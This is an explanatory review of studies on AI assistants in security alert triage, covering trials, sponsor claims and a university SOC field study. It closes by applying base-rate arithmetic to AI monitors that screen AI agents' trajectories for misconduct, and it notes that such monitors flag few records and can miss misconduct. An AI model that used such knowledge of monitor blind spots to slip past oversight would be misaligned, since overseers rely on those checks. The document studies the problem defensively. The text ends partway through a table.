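# AI in Security Operations as Evidence for Automating AI Oversight

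## How alerts are sorted and how the work is measured

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computer systems for attacks and responds to them. Software raises alerts about suspicious activity, and analysts decide which alerts need action. Most alerts are harmless, and there are usually more alerts than the analysts can examine. Vendors now sell AI assistants that do part of this sorting, and say that analysts who use them clear far more alerts with no loss of quality. The claim matters outside computer security because AI developers plan to supervise their own AI systems in a similar way, with AI sorting the cases and people checking a few. How far the security results support that plan depends on how SOCs work and what the studies of them measure.

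### From alert to closure

Programs such as Zeek, an open-source network monitor, automatically compare traffic with a set of rules and raise an alert when something matches. Other tools watch individual computers. A central system collects all the alerts on one screen and often groups related ones into a single "incident" for an analyst to open and close. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) describes how analysts work in tiers. Junior staff in tier 1 do triage, where they first sort alerts into those that need action and those they can close. Tier 2 investigates the harder cases, and tier 3 handles major incidents and hunts for attackers that no alert has revealed.

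*'Give Me Structure'* (Kersten, Mulders and colleagues, 2023), a study conducted with a commercial SOC in Eindhoven, describes four kinds of information that a tier 1 analyst looks for: whether the alert concerns anything the centre is responsible for, whether other alerts have gone off around it, how the machine normally behaves, and whether there is any sign that an attack succeeded. The analyst then either passes the alert up as "interesting" or closes it. Much of this work depends on habit and personal knowledge, and accuracy varies a good deal between analysts.

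A break-in at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois illustrates the sequence. Yang, Chen and colleagues reconstructed it from the centre's records in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*. At 03:42 on 10 November 2021 an attacker reached a database server on which one username had no password. Two minutes later the attacker downloaded three files to the server and began using it to scan other machines. The break-in itself set off no alert. The first alert came at 03:44, when the server contacted 250 outside hosts within five seconds. By 07:11, when an analyst recognised the attack and cut the server off, there had been 1,101 alerts; a machine on that network normally sets off 0.14 in four hours. About an hour later the team confirmed through outside vendors that one of the files was malicious, and that evening it blocked outside access to the same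 database software on certain servers. The forensic work had to wait until 23 December for a copy of the compromised machine.

That delay was ordinary, as investigations of the 28 attacks since 2016 with usable dates took 53 days on average. The records also showed that the same attacker had scanned the network on five days about a month earlier. Those scans set off five alerts, too weak a signal to draw anyone's attention.

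### More alerts than anyone can read

The Illinois SOC has nine members. Between December 2020 and July 2022, its network monitor raised 14.4 million alerts, about 25,000 a day. An automatic blocker handled 45% of them, which left nearly 14,000 a day for people. When Yang and colleagues sorted the alerts by cause, 27% came from failed attacks, 49% came from benign triggers, and 24% had no clear explanation. Successful attacks caused 1,114 alerts, or 0.01%. Nearly all of those probably came from the one database break-in, so the number of separate successful attacks was even smaller.

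A benign trigger is a correct alert with an innocent explanation. For example, a rule may correctly flag outdated Java software that the organisation knows about and has decided to keep. An analyst has to know the organisation as well as the attack to dismiss such an alert safely. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic found that practitioners attributed most of their apparent false alarms to benign triggers.

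The Illinois network is unusually open to outside researchers, and other alert queues look different. The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) reports that alerts about companies' own use of AI rose by 685% between February and June 2026. Of these alerts, 94.1% were noise and 5.8% were genuine risks. A "genuine risk" is a broader category than a successful attack, which explains some of the gap between 5.8% and 0.01%.

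Estimates of how many alerts go unexamined vary just as widely. *As AI adoption grows, more security alerts are ignored* (Davison, 2026) summarises a survey of 250 professionals for the vendor Prophet Security, in which organisations left 28% of alerts uninvestigated on average. An investigation took about 75 minutes, and three-quarters of the organisations received more than 50 alerts a day. At that pace, 50 full investigations would take over 60 hours of work. *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024) cites a much higher figure, up to 67% of incidents unresolved. That figure comes from a report by another vendor, Vectra AI, which surveyed 2,000 analysts, according to *90% of SOC analysts believe current threat detection tools are effective* (Security Magazine, 2023). Both companies have a commercial interest in a large backlog, and although there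 is little doubt that one exists, its size is uncertain.

### Measuring the sorting

The measures are easiest to see on a small invented example. An analyst sorts 100 alerts, of which 10 are truly malicious.

| | Flagged for action | Closed as harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly malicious | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Truly harmless | 6 | 84 | 90 |
| Total | 14 | 86 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of cases in the queue that are malicious, here 10%. Recall is the share of malicious cases that the analyst catches, which is 8 of 10, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are malicious, which is 8 of 14, or 57%. The two attacks that the analyst closed as harmless are false negatives, or misses, and the six harmless alerts that she flagged are false alarms.

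Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is a poor measure of an analyst's work. The analyst in the table scores 92%, but someone who closed every alert without looking would score 90% while catching no attacks.

Precision also depends heavily on the base rate. When attacks are rare enough, even a very accurate sorter produces mostly false alarms. If 100 of a million alerts were malicious, roughly the Illinois rate, the same analyst with the same skill would catch 80 of them. She would also flag about 66,700 harmless alerts, so only one flag in about 830 would be right. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, call this a main driver of alert fatigue and credit the formal argument to Axelsson, who made it two decades ago.

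Throughput is the work done per unit of human time, such as alerts closed per hour or attacks found per analyst minute. Suppose the 100 alerts take the analyst 200 minutes and she finds 8 attacks, or 2.4 an hour. With an AI assistant she finishes in 100 minutes, but she accepts some wrong verdicts and finds only 6. She now closes alerts twice as fast and finds 3.6 attacks an hour, half again as many as before, but her recall has dropped from 80% to 60%.

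Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how the time she saves is used. Suppose 200 such alerts arrive, 20 of them attacks, and she has 200 minutes. Alone, she gets through half the queue and finds 8 of the 20 attacks. With the assistant, she gets through the whole queue and finds 12. If her employer instead uses the saved time to cut staff, recall on the alerts reviewed is still lower, but no additional alerts are reviewed to compensate. To distinguish these cases, a study has to measure recall over the whole queue, including alerts that nobody opened.

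SOCs seldom judge themselves that way. *Staffing Is Top SOC Challenge Even as AI Proliferates, Says SANS* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that "number of incidents handled" has been their most common metric for ten years running in surveys by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. Another common measure is mean time to resolution, the average time an analyst takes to close an incident after opening it. An analyst who closes a real attack as a false alarm after two minutes improves both numbers.

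A miss usually does more harm than a false alarm because it leaves an attacker inside the network, while a false alarm only takes up some of an analyst's time. Ndichu and colleagues treat the possible damage from a miss as unlimited, and report that production systems that filter alerts automatically typically aim to suppress fewer than 2% of the malicious ones. The standard cautionary case is the breach of the American retailer Target, where security tools raised alerts but the SOC failed to act on them. *CORTEX* (2025), which proposes an AI triage system, cites the case alongside an IBM figure of 241 days to identify and contain a breach.

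The rule has exceptions, since a false alarm can lead staff to disconnect a machine that the business needs. False alarms also cause misses, because analysts who face a steady stream of them start to skim by severity score or silence whole categories of alert. In Prophet's survey, 40% of respondents said their organisations had switched off detection rules, or considered it, because they had too few people to investigate the results.

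### What different studies can show

Recall is hard to measure in live work because nobody has a list of the attacks that got through. The Illinois SOC eventually discovered 11 successful attacks in the period with alert data, and the network alerts could not have revealed 4 of them. The count excludes any attacks it never discovered.

Researchers can avoid this problem with a randomised trial on prepared tasks. They assign the tool to analysts at random, so a difference between the groups that is too large to be luck comes from the tool. They also know the right answer to each case, so they can count the misses. Kersten and colleagues ran a controlled experiment with much of this structure, although it tested a written procedure rather than AI. Ten tier 1 analysts each judged 80 alerts from a pool of 200, some of them with the procedure and some without. The pool came from a real customer's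 network, to which the researchers added their own staged attacks, and a tier 2 analyst's verdicts served as the correct answers. Analysts who followed the procedure were 2.5 times more likely to judge an alert correctly.

This control makes a trial less like the real job. Ten people is a small sample. A prepared set needs enough attacks to measure recall, so it has a higher share of attacks than most live queues, and participants who expect to find something may look harder than they would at the end of a shift. The largest measured gain from AI in this field comes from a trial that Microsoft ran on phishing, so the choice of tasks and rules in trials deserves close attention.

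Bono and colleagues at Microsoft used real incidents to compare 89 organisations that had begun using Security Copilot, the company's AI assistant for analysts, with 88 that had not. The two groups were matched to look equally likely to adopt it, based on factors such as industry, country and existing security products. The data covered 95,522 incidents over six months. The study compared how much each group's results changed from before adoption to after. For example, if the average time to close an incident fell from 60 minutes to 40 among adopters and from 60 to 50 among the rest, the method would attribute only the extra 10-minute reduction to the tool.

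This shows ordinary work much better than a laboratory can, but it is weaker evidence that the tool caused the change. An organisation may buy an AI assistant in the same month that a bigger budget lets it hire more analysts, and the authors acknowledge that they cannot separate the two effects. They add that the organisations with the most to gain are the most likely to buy, so even a real effect would be larger than others could expect. They also measured only time, not whether the analysts closed the incidents correctly.

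Surveys of users and buyers are the easiest evidence to collect and the weakest on performance. In Prophet's survey, 72% of the organisations already using AI said it had cut investigation time by at least a quarter. These are self-reports collected for a company that sells such tools, and respondents can't report attacks that nobody noticed. Surveys are better for finding out what people do. In the SANS survey, 79% of respondents used AI or machine learning tools but only 36% had built them into a defined workflow, which is a reason to doubt that everyday use resembles the orderly conditions of a trial.

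Strong evidence is scarce. Ndichu and colleagues graded 87 core studies of AI for alert screening by where the system was tested, and only a small subset had tested one in production or in the field.

### The same problem in AI oversight

AI developers face a similar problem in choosing which few records people will read. An AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks largely on its own, leaves a trajectory, which is the full record of one run, including its messages, tool calls and, where available, its reasoning. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026). People can't read all of those records, and *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) advises reviewers with large collections to read a sample and draw extra cases from rare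 but important categories. Developers therefore also use monitors, AI systems that read the records of other AI systems and flag suspected misconduct. Anthropic's monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, roughly 100,000 a week, and people review about 50. At OpenAI, *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes several layers of automated review before any human response, and the company's reporting implies that between 0.001% and 0.01% of internal coding trajectories were escalated for review. The base-rate arithmetic applies here too. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a monitor looking for rare behaviour can be wrong more often than right when it raises a flag, even if it flags only a small share of the harmless records. Misconduct that a monitor fails to flag is a false negative in the same sense as an attack that an analyst closes as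 harmless.

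## The case that AI makes security analysts faster and more accurate

The best evidence that AI helps with security work comes from randomised trials. Besides its phishing trial, Microsoft has published three trials of tools it sells, and the Cloud Security Alliance (2025), a not-for-profit industry association, has published one of an AI investigator from Dropzone AI. Nearly 800 people took part in these four trials. In each, people with the AI tool were on the whole faster and more accurate than people without it.

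People using the tools were more accurate as well as faster, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the gain in speed. Random assignment also avoids the main weakness of Microsoft's comparison between organisations that adopted Security Copilot and those that did not, which is that adopters may have been improving for other reasons. The results were in the same direction for novices and veterans, for incident investigation and routine administration, and for products from two companies.

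### Security Copilot with novices and professionals

Edelman, Bono and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security*, tested Microsoft's assistant with novices and professionals. In October 2023 they recruited novices with basic IT skills and no particular knowledge of security to stand in for interns and new hires. Around the turn of the year they repeated the test with professionals who did security work for Microsoft and other large companies through a staffing agency. The results cover 149 novices and 147 professionals, and 110 of the professionals had at least five years' experience.

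All participants used a practice version of Defender XDR, the Microsoft console where analysts investigate incidents, containing traces of two staged attacks. In one, an intruder moved from machine to machine and spread ransomware. In the other, a fraudster took over a mailbox, sent scam emails from it and deleted the sent copies. A random half of each group also had Copilot. Participants answered multiple-choice questions about the attacker's scripts, the facts of the incident and the right response, and wrote a summary of the incident.

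| Task | Professionals' score with / without Copilot | Professionals' time with Copilot | Novices' score with / without Copilot | Novices' time with Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's scripts (out of 5) | 3.97 / 3.54 | 10% less | 3.84 / 2.87 | 22% less |
| Facts of the incident (out of 5) | 3.13 / 3.15 | 21% less | 3.59 / 2.88 | 17% less |
| Right response (out of 5) | 2.97 / 2.95 | 26% more | 3.87 / 2.70 | 19% less |
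| Written summary (key facts, out of 15) | 6.95 / 4.67 | 46% less | 10.61 / 5.89 | 29% less |
| Overall (questions only, out of 15) | 9.74 / 9.07 | 23% less | 9.67 / 7.15 | 26% less |

The times are estimates that hold accuracy constant. The overall scores are lower than the sum of the scores on the three sets of questions, possibly because the researchers dropped unserious answers separately for each task.

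Novices improved on every task with Copilot. They averaged 9.67 points, more than the professionals did without it. This may be the most attractive result in any of the trials for employers who can't find experienced analysts. The comparison slightly favors Copilot, though, because the professionals had to work without their usual tools.

The professionals' gains were smaller and less consistent. Their 7% overall improvement came from the questions about scripts, where Copilot can explain what a piece of code does. Professionals with and without Copilot scored practically the same on the questions about the facts of the incident and the response. Those with Copilot also took longer on the response questions. Edelman and colleagues attribute this to Copilot's loading time, often more than 20 seconds, on by far the shortest task. This explanation is plausible, and a software update could fix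 the delay.

Professionals gained most from Copilot on the written summaries, which took 46% less time and contained 49% more of the key facts. However, a language model scored each summary against a list of 15 facts, and the researchers did not ask it to look for unsupported claims. A summary with seven of the listed facts and three invented ones would have scored seven, so the scoring measured recall but not precision. Participants could also paste in Copilot's own summary unchanged, in which case the score reflected Copilot's work rather than theirs. Even without Copilot, novices included more of the key facts than unaided professionals did, so the scoring probably rewarded writing more down more than it rewarded understanding the attack.

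Almost everyone liked the tool, and 97% of the professionals wanted to use it again for the same task. Novices believed that Copilot saved them 38 minutes on average, but the group without it finished only five minutes later. Edelman and colleagues suggest that the novices may have been estimating how long it would have taken them to do equally good work unaided. Even so, a gap that large is a reason to be cautious about surveys such as Prophet Security's, in which organisations estimate their own savings.

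### Trials with administrators

Microsoft's researchers then studied administrators, the staff who manage accounts, devices and access rules. Their work differs from alert triage but overlaps with it, since an analyst often has to find out why a login failed or whether a device complies with company policy.

For *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators*, Bono and Xu (2024) recruited 182 freelancers on Upwork and reported results for 181. About half had less than a year's experience managing devices. The participants traced failed sign-ins, worked out how a policy would affect users and diagnosed devices that broke the rules. Good-faith work earned between $70 and $130, and the top rates went to people who were both fast and accurate. Participants without Copilot could use any other tool, and a quarter of them used another AI, mostly ChatGPT. The trial therefore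 measured what Copilot adds to the help people can already find, which is a harder test than a comparison with no AI.

Participants with Copilot scored 6.97 points out of 11, 34.53% more than the 5.18 scored by those without it, and took 29.79% less time at equal accuracy. Bono and Xu consider such gains more or less expected, given similar findings in programming, consulting, legal analysis and customer support.

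More than half of the extra 1.79 points came from three questions that required a written answer, on which the unaided group averaged only 0.67 points out of 3. The difference on the four multiple-choice questions was small enough to be chance. Bono and Xu conclude that Copilot helps most with complex work that requires collecting and combining information from several places. Written answers may also favour whoever can produce text quickly, particularly as a language model again did the marking by looking for key facts. The questions that asked participants to tick every correct option lend some support to Bono and Xu's reading, because Copilot users scored 22% higher on them even though they involved no writing.

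Bono, Cheng and Lozano (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent*, tested a more specialised tool, an agent that reads an organisation's conditional access policies and suggests changes. These policies are rules about who may sign in to the organisation's systems and under what conditions. The 162 participants were again freelancers, but 129 had more than three years' experience in identity management. They had to merge two overlapping policies, find which standard protections were missing, plan the gradual rollout of a new policy, and bring new users under existing policies.

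Participants with the agent's suggestions scored 2.66 points out of 4, 48% more than the 1.80 scored by those without, and took 43% less time at equal accuracy. They did better on all four tasks. For example, 76% of them added the new users correctly, compared with 49% of those without the agent. These gains are much larger than the 7% that security professionals got from Copilot two years earlier, although most participants in this study were experienced too. AI evidently helps experienced people, not just beginners, at least when the tool fits the task closely.

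### Reading the percentages

Raw times are misleading in these trials because some people without the tool gave up. In the novice round of the Security Copilot trial, many of them guessed or left questions blank, which takes very little time. Microsoft's researchers therefore use the relationship between time and score among unaided participants to estimate how long that group would have needed to match the AI group's average score. They compare this estimate with the time the AI group took, then repeat the calculation on many random resamples of the data to see how much the result varies.

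In the Conditional Access trial, participants without the agent averaged about 62 minutes and those with it about 40, a raw saving of 35%. The published saving is higher, at 43%, which implies that the unaided group would have needed about 71 minutes to match the other group's score.

The method assumes that extra time improves accuracy at a predictable rate, even beyond the level the average unaided person reached. But an administrator who doesn't understand a policy may not understand it any better after another hour. The assumption matters little here, where the raw time saving is already large, but more for the novices in the earlier trial, whose raw times differed by only five minutes.

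A percentage cut in time per task produces a larger percentage rise in throughput. The professionals who used Security Copilot took 23% less time, so they could do about 30% more work of the same quality in an hour. A 43% cut in time would allow about 75% more work.

These figures all come from tools older than those on sale today. The assistant that Edelman and colleagues tested in 2023 was an early product that took 20 seconds to open, and the models behind such tools have improved greatly since. Analysts who use no AI are also becoming an unrealistic point of comparison. A quarter of Bono and Xu's unaided administrators already used some other AI in 2024, and most respondents to the SANS survey now use AI or machine learning tools. A current assistant might therefore perform far better than Copilot did in 2023 and still add less to what its users already have.

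### The Dropzone study and its headline

In July and August 2025 the Cloud Security Alliance randomly divided 148 people with varying experience of SOC work and incident response into two groups. One group investigated alerts with Dropzone AI, and the other worked by hand with Amazon's GuardDuty and Microsoft's Sentinel. Each participant investigated two cases, an alert about unauthorised access to files in Amazon's cloud storage and a run of failed logins that suggested someone was trying stolen passwords in bulk. The Alliance scored the answers against ideal responses that experts had prepared.

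The group with AI finished the first case 45% faster and the second 61% faster. The published figures give no reason to doubt these large time savings, but the accuracy figures are harder to interpret.

Both the Alliance and Dropzone advertise accuracy gains of 22% on the first case and 29% on the second. These don't match the same study's accuracy scores as reported in Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'*, which were 97% with AI and 86% without on the first case, and 85% and 81% on the second. Those scores give gains of 11 and 4 percentage points, or 13% and 5% in relative terms. Errors fell by 79% on the first case and 21% on the second, which doesn't match the advertised figures either. The advertised gain is also larger on the second case, while the gap in scores is larger on the first. The 22% and 29% must come from some other measure, unless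 one set of figures is mistaken.

Dropzone has described that measure in two ways. On the download page for the study, Dropzone AI's *Beyond the Hype*, the gain is in "accuracy in identifying required actions". In a blog post, Dropzone AI's *CSA Benchmark Study*, analysts with AI were 22–29% "more likely to reach the correct conclusion". The download page is probably more accurate, because a gain that large in correct conclusions ought to show up in the scores of 97% and 86%, which are only 11 points apart. If so, the 22–29% figure concerns what analysts thought should happen next, such as locking an account, rather than whether they judged the alert correctly. The Alliance's press release refers only to "accuracy scores", so the question remains open. For the accuracy of the analysts' judgements, 11 and 4 points are the safer figures.

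The 4-point gap on the login case may not reflect a real difference. If the scores are the shares of participants who got the case right, and the two groups were about equal in size, a gap of at least 4 points would appear about half the time even if the tool had no effect on accuracy. A gap of at least 11 points, as on the cloud storage case, would appear only once or twice in a hundred trials. The tool therefore probably improved accuracy on the cloud storage case and may not have improved it on the login case. That would still be a good result for Dropzone, because the tool cut the time spent on the login case by 61%.

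Analysts with AI also kept up completeness and detail "even under fatigue", according to the public summary of the Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025). The underlying figures only partly support this. On a seven-point checklist of investigative steps, completeness fell in the second case by 29% among analysts working by hand and by 16% among those with AI. The manual group's reports also got shorter by 20% to 27%, while the AI group wrote as much as before or slightly more. Analysts with AI held up better on both measures, but their accuracy fell by 12 points, compared with 5 for the manual group. The login case, which came second, may have been harder, and a study with only two different cases can't separate difficulty from fatigue. Dropzone's claim of "no quality degradation over time" does not fit these numbers.

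### Who ran the trials and who chose the tasks

Microsoft employees ran the trials of Microsoft's tools. Dropzone is a corporate member of the Cloud Security Alliance and supported the study of its own product. The Alliance says its analysts handled the data and that Dropzone had no influence on the content. Dropzone AI (2025) described the study in the same press release as both "independent" and conducted "in partnership with" the Alliance.

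Random assignment limits a sponsor's influence over the measurements, but the sponsor still chooses the tasks, the scoring and the figures to advertise. Chance decides who gets the tool, and a multiple-choice answer is right or wrong whoever pays for the marking. Microsoft's researchers have also published findings unfavourable to the company, including the slower response task and the novices' sevenfold overestimate of the time they had saved.

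The choice of tasks probably matters most. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that theirs were "closely linked to Copilot's capabilities" and that real work will match the tool less neatly. For example, participants were asked to explain a script, which Copilot could do, but an analyst on shift first has to notice that a script is worth explaining. The researchers reply that the questions about the facts of the incident cut across the tool's separate functions, and that novices scored 25% higher on them with Copilot. But Copilot made no difference to professionals' scores on the same questions, which undermines this reply. The tool and the test match even more closely in the Conditional Access trial, where the four tasks are the four jobs that Microsoft designed the agent to do. Such a trial can show that the agent does those jobs, but not how much of an administrator's week they take up.

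Vendors' advertising also makes some study results sound better than they were. Microsoft's *Speed, Accuracy and Sentiment Gains you can get with Copilot*, a leaflet about the trial with 147 professionals, calls the results "astounding" and lists faster work on scripts, incident reports and summaries. It leaves out the response task, on which Copilot users were slower. Dropzone claims on its download page that "94% of skeptical SOC analysts" became advocates of AI, but its blog post reports that participants' average attitude to AI was 8.6 out of 10 before the study.

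The gains are probably real despite these limitations. Two companies with different products and methods both found improvements, and the time savings in particular are so large that selective reporting is unlikely to explain them. But the exact percentages are best treated as results for tasks that suited the tool.

### Confirming an attack and missing one

These four trials provide very little evidence about missed attacks. In none of them did participants have to pick out attacks from a queue of alerts, unlike in Microsoft's phishing trial, where people did this with reported emails. Participants in the Security Copilot trial knew they were looking at an incident and answered questions about it, and the administrators had no attacker to find.

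The Dropzone study comes closest to an analyst's ordinary work, but Dropzone says both cases were tier 2 investigations, which had already passed triage. The study's report, as quoted by Virtualization Review, describes them as investigations "where humans are needed to validate a malicious finding". If both cases were real attacks, as this implies, an analyst who called every alert malicious would have been right both times. That habit would be useless in a live queue, where most alerts are harmless. Accuracy on such cases doesn't show how often an analyst with AI would close a real attack as harmless.

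One task in the Conditional Access trial does penalise people for overlooking things. Participants had a complete list of standard protections and had to say which ones the organisation lacked. The researchers used the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into a single number between 0 and 1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The average was 0.15 without the agent and 0.46 with it. This tripling is the largest improvement in the trial, and Bono and colleagues offer it as a sign that AI is well suited to checks that span a whole system. But 0.46 is still low. Someone could get that score by finding only 30% of the gaps and raising no false alarms, or by finding every gap but being wrong about most of what they flagged. The difference is large for security, but the trial's published averages don't distinguish between the two.

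It is also unclear how people behave when the AI is wrong. Bono and colleagues say they did not measure over-reliance. Over-reliance means accepting a wrong answer that one's own check would have caught, so it can only appear when the AI errs. In the Dropzone study, both groups rated their confidence at 3.6 to 3.7 out of 4, which Virtualization Review takes as a sign that the improvement did not come from over-reliance. But if Dropzone's tool was right about both alerts, a participant who copied its findings without thinking would have done very well and felt as confident as anyone else.

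Supporters can partly answer this by pointing out that analysts can spend the time they save on alerts that nobody would otherwise have opened. If "45% faster" means 45% less time, an analyst who spends six hours a day on escalated cases would save about 2.7 hours. At the 75 minutes per investigation reported in Prophet Security's survey, that is enough for two more investigations a day. The benefit depends on the faster investigations being as reliable on harmless alerts and disguised attacks as they were on the two prepared cases.

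Dropzone goes further and says that AI agents already "completely automate" tier 1 triage. The study with the Cloud Security Alliance did not test that claim.

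## The case that the gains are unproven in live work

Doubters can accept these trials' results and still question whether the gains appear in everyday work. The trials assigned the AI at random but used prepared tasks, while in the studies of live work, organisations or analysts chose whether to use AI. No published study appears to have given an AI assistant to a random half of the analysts in a working SOC and compared how well each half handled the queue. Microsoft's researchers call their phishing trial, *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025), "field-grade", but its participants also worked on prepared material. Virtualization Review reports that the investigations in the Dropzone study were simulated.

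The wider literature contains little evidence from live work. Ndichu and colleagues graded 87 core studies, of which only nine used real SOC data or an operating SOC. Only two of those nine concerned generative AI. One is Microsoft's trial of Security Copilot with novices and professionals, which used staged attacks. The other is a field study of how analysts in one organisation used a language model. Ndichu and colleagues also found very few negative or null results, which suggests that disappointing tests often go unpublished. They advise readers to treat the published figures as upper bounds.

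### Microsoft's customers before and after adoption

The main evidence from live work is Microsoft's comparison of organisations that adopted Security Copilot with similar ones that did not. Bono and colleagues report that adoption was associated with a 30.13% reduction in mean time to resolution in the third month. In the first month, adopters took about 3% longer than the comparison group's results would predict, and in the second they took about 13% less time.

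Only the third month's estimate was statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.049, just under the usual 5% limit. If Copilot made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 5% of the time. But the researchers tested three months, which makes a false positive more likely. If the tests were independent and Copilot had no effect, the probability that at least one would pass the limit would be 1 − 0.95³, or 14%. Results from the same organisations in successive months are not independent, so the true probability probably lies between 5% and 14%. A p-value so close to the limit also leaves the size of the effect very uncertain, as the data are compatible with a true cut anywhere from near zero to half or more.

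The study is less precise than its 95,522 incidents suggest. Whole organisations adopted Copilot, so the comparison rests on 177 organisations, however many incidents each one handled.

The 30% figure has reasonable support, but other causes could explain it. Analysts need time to learn a new tool, so if Copilot worked, we would expect its benefit to grow over three months, as it did. Bono and colleagues also found that the estimate held under several changes to their statistical model. But new staff hired around the same time could produce the same pattern. Organisations may also tend to buy help after an unusually bad spell, in which case their times would have improved anyway.

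Mean time to resolution can also fall without analysts handling any incident faster. Suppose a SOC closes ten incidents a week at 60 minutes each and leaves ten trivial ones untouched. It buys an AI assistant, and its analysts now close the trivial ones too, at 10 minutes each. The mean drops from 60 minutes to 35, although the serious incidents take as long as before. The SOC benefits from covering its whole queue, but the 42% drop in the mean does not show that analysts handle each incident faster.

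More seriously, the study did not measure whether analysts closed incidents correctly. In a simulation reported in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a language model read each alert, along with up to 25 of the events behind it and details of the people and machines involved, then decided whether to close it. It cut false alarms from 32.7 a day to about 3. It also closed between 21 and 31 of the 59 alerts in which the evidence it saw included part of an attack. Recall fell from 53% to between 30% and 37%, because 12 to 17 attacks that the system had detected no longer had any open alert. Judged only by the size of the queue or the time taken to clear it, the model would look very successful. The model closed alerts on its own, while Copilot's users made their own decisions, so its error rate doesn't carry over to them. But a study that records only time cannot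 show whether faster work came with more wrongly closed incidents.

### The follow-up and the advertising

Bono, Grana and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI in Live Operations*, partly measured quality. They studied 378 organisations that had adopted Copilot, again without random assignment, and examined four outcomes: the number of alerts in each incident, the probability that someone reopened a closed incident, the time to classify alerts about possible data leaks, and the time to resolve conflicts between device policies. All four improved in the main analysis.

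The reopening rate is the closest measure of accuracy, because analysts may reopen an incident when they find they closed it wrongly. In the main model, the probability of reopening fell by 68%. Without data filtering, it fell by only 19%, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.137). Because the result depends so much on which incidents the researchers exclude, it is weak evidence that quality improved.

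Even a reliable fall in reopenings would be hard to interpret. When an analyst wrongly closes an attack as harmless, the incident is reopened only if somebody notices the mistake. If the AI's written explanation persuades colleagues that a case is settled, they may reopen fewer incidents, even when the closure was wrong. The number of alerts per incident is also hard to interpret. It may fall because analysts stop attacks sooner, or because incidents that close early have less time to collect alerts, whether or not the attack has ended.

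Microsoft presents these results much less cautiously in its marketing. One leaflet states that organisations using Copilot "report" a 30% reduction in mean time to resolution, but Microsoft's researchers estimated that figure from incident records, not from reports by the organisations. The researchers also said that unobserved differences between the organisations prevented them from identifying the cause. The same leaflet says that the 23% fall in alerts per incident allows analysts to resolve threats earlier in an attack. In another leaflet, Microsoft cites the 68.44% fall in reopenings, the figure from the filtered data, as evidence that teams are "getting it right the first time".

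### An assistant inside a university SOC

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually close view of AI in one working SOC. Two doctoral students worked shifts as tier 1 analysts at a large American university for about 14 months and built an assistant for the job. When an analyst loads a ticket, which is the record of an alert, the assistant searches the logs, checks outside addresses against reputation services, identifies the device and its owner, and drafts a closing report. It can read the SOC's systems but can't change them, and the analyst makes the final decision. For the last four months, the researchers offered it to more experienced analysts, who chose when to use it.

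The researchers compared the assistant's draft with the analyst's final report for 108 tickets. Six analysts used the assistant, but three of them handled 100 of the tickets. The analysts used some or all of the draft's text in 98 tickets (91%) but kept its verdict of benign, uncertain or malicious in only 72 (67%). They tended to accept the evidence the assistant had gathered and then decide the verdict themselves. In 34 tickets, they removed the action the draft recommended but kept nearly all the rest of its text.

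Much of the disagreement came from local knowledge that the analysts had and the assistant had no way to look up. The assistant called 40 alerts uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of those as benign. Fifteen of the 26 involved the same service, which makes a private computer reachable from the internet. The service looks suspicious in isolation, but students at the university often set it up. A prepared exercise rarely tests this kind of knowledge, because participants from outside the organisation can't be expected to have it.

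According to the published counts, analysts changed 36 of the assistant's verdicts, making 34 of them less serious, and accepted all 38 of its benign verdicts. These decisions may well have been right, since many alerts in a typical queue are harmless. But any missed attack would be among the 71 tickets that analysts closed as benign, and nobody independently reinvestigated those tickets. Banstola and colleagues acknowledge that analysts who had read the assistant's reasoning were not independent judges of its accuracy, and they suggest hiring others to redo some of the work.

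The records contain some clear errors. In one draft, the assistant reported that a piece of malware was on a university computer, when the alert had mentioned it only as background. In another, it invented a suspicious web address that appeared in neither the alert nor any search result, which the analyst discovered by asking where the address had come from. These cases show that analysts sometimes checked the assistant's work, but not how often similar errors got through, since an error that nobody caught would look like an ordinary closed ticket.

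A tool also saves time only if people use it, and participants in a trial use it because the researchers ask them to. At the university, analysts ran only three tickets through the assistant in the first month. They always attached screenshots from the original sources to their reports, and they did not want to rely on the assistant's written account instead. Use rose sharply after the researchers made the assistant capture screenshots too. Over the last four weeks, analysts used it on 47.9% of the SOC's tickets. If it saved 40% of the time on those tickets and the others were similar, the SOC would have saved about 19% of its total time on tickets.

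### How much time the assistant saved

Banstola and colleagues estimated a time saving of 30–50% for the three main users. They timed each ticket from when an analyst loaded it into the assistant until the analyst closed it. They had no such records for tickets handled by hand, so they asked the analysts to estimate those times before the assistant arrived.

| Analyst | Tickets | Median time with the assistant | Analyst's estimate of time by hand | Saving the analyst later reported |
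|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | 42 | 9.9 minutes | 10–20 minutes | About half |
| A3 | 39 | 7.6 minutes | About 15 minutes, up to an hour for a novel case | About 40% |
| A5 | 19 | 20.6 minutes | 8 minutes if routine, 20–30 if complex | 10 minutes a ticket |

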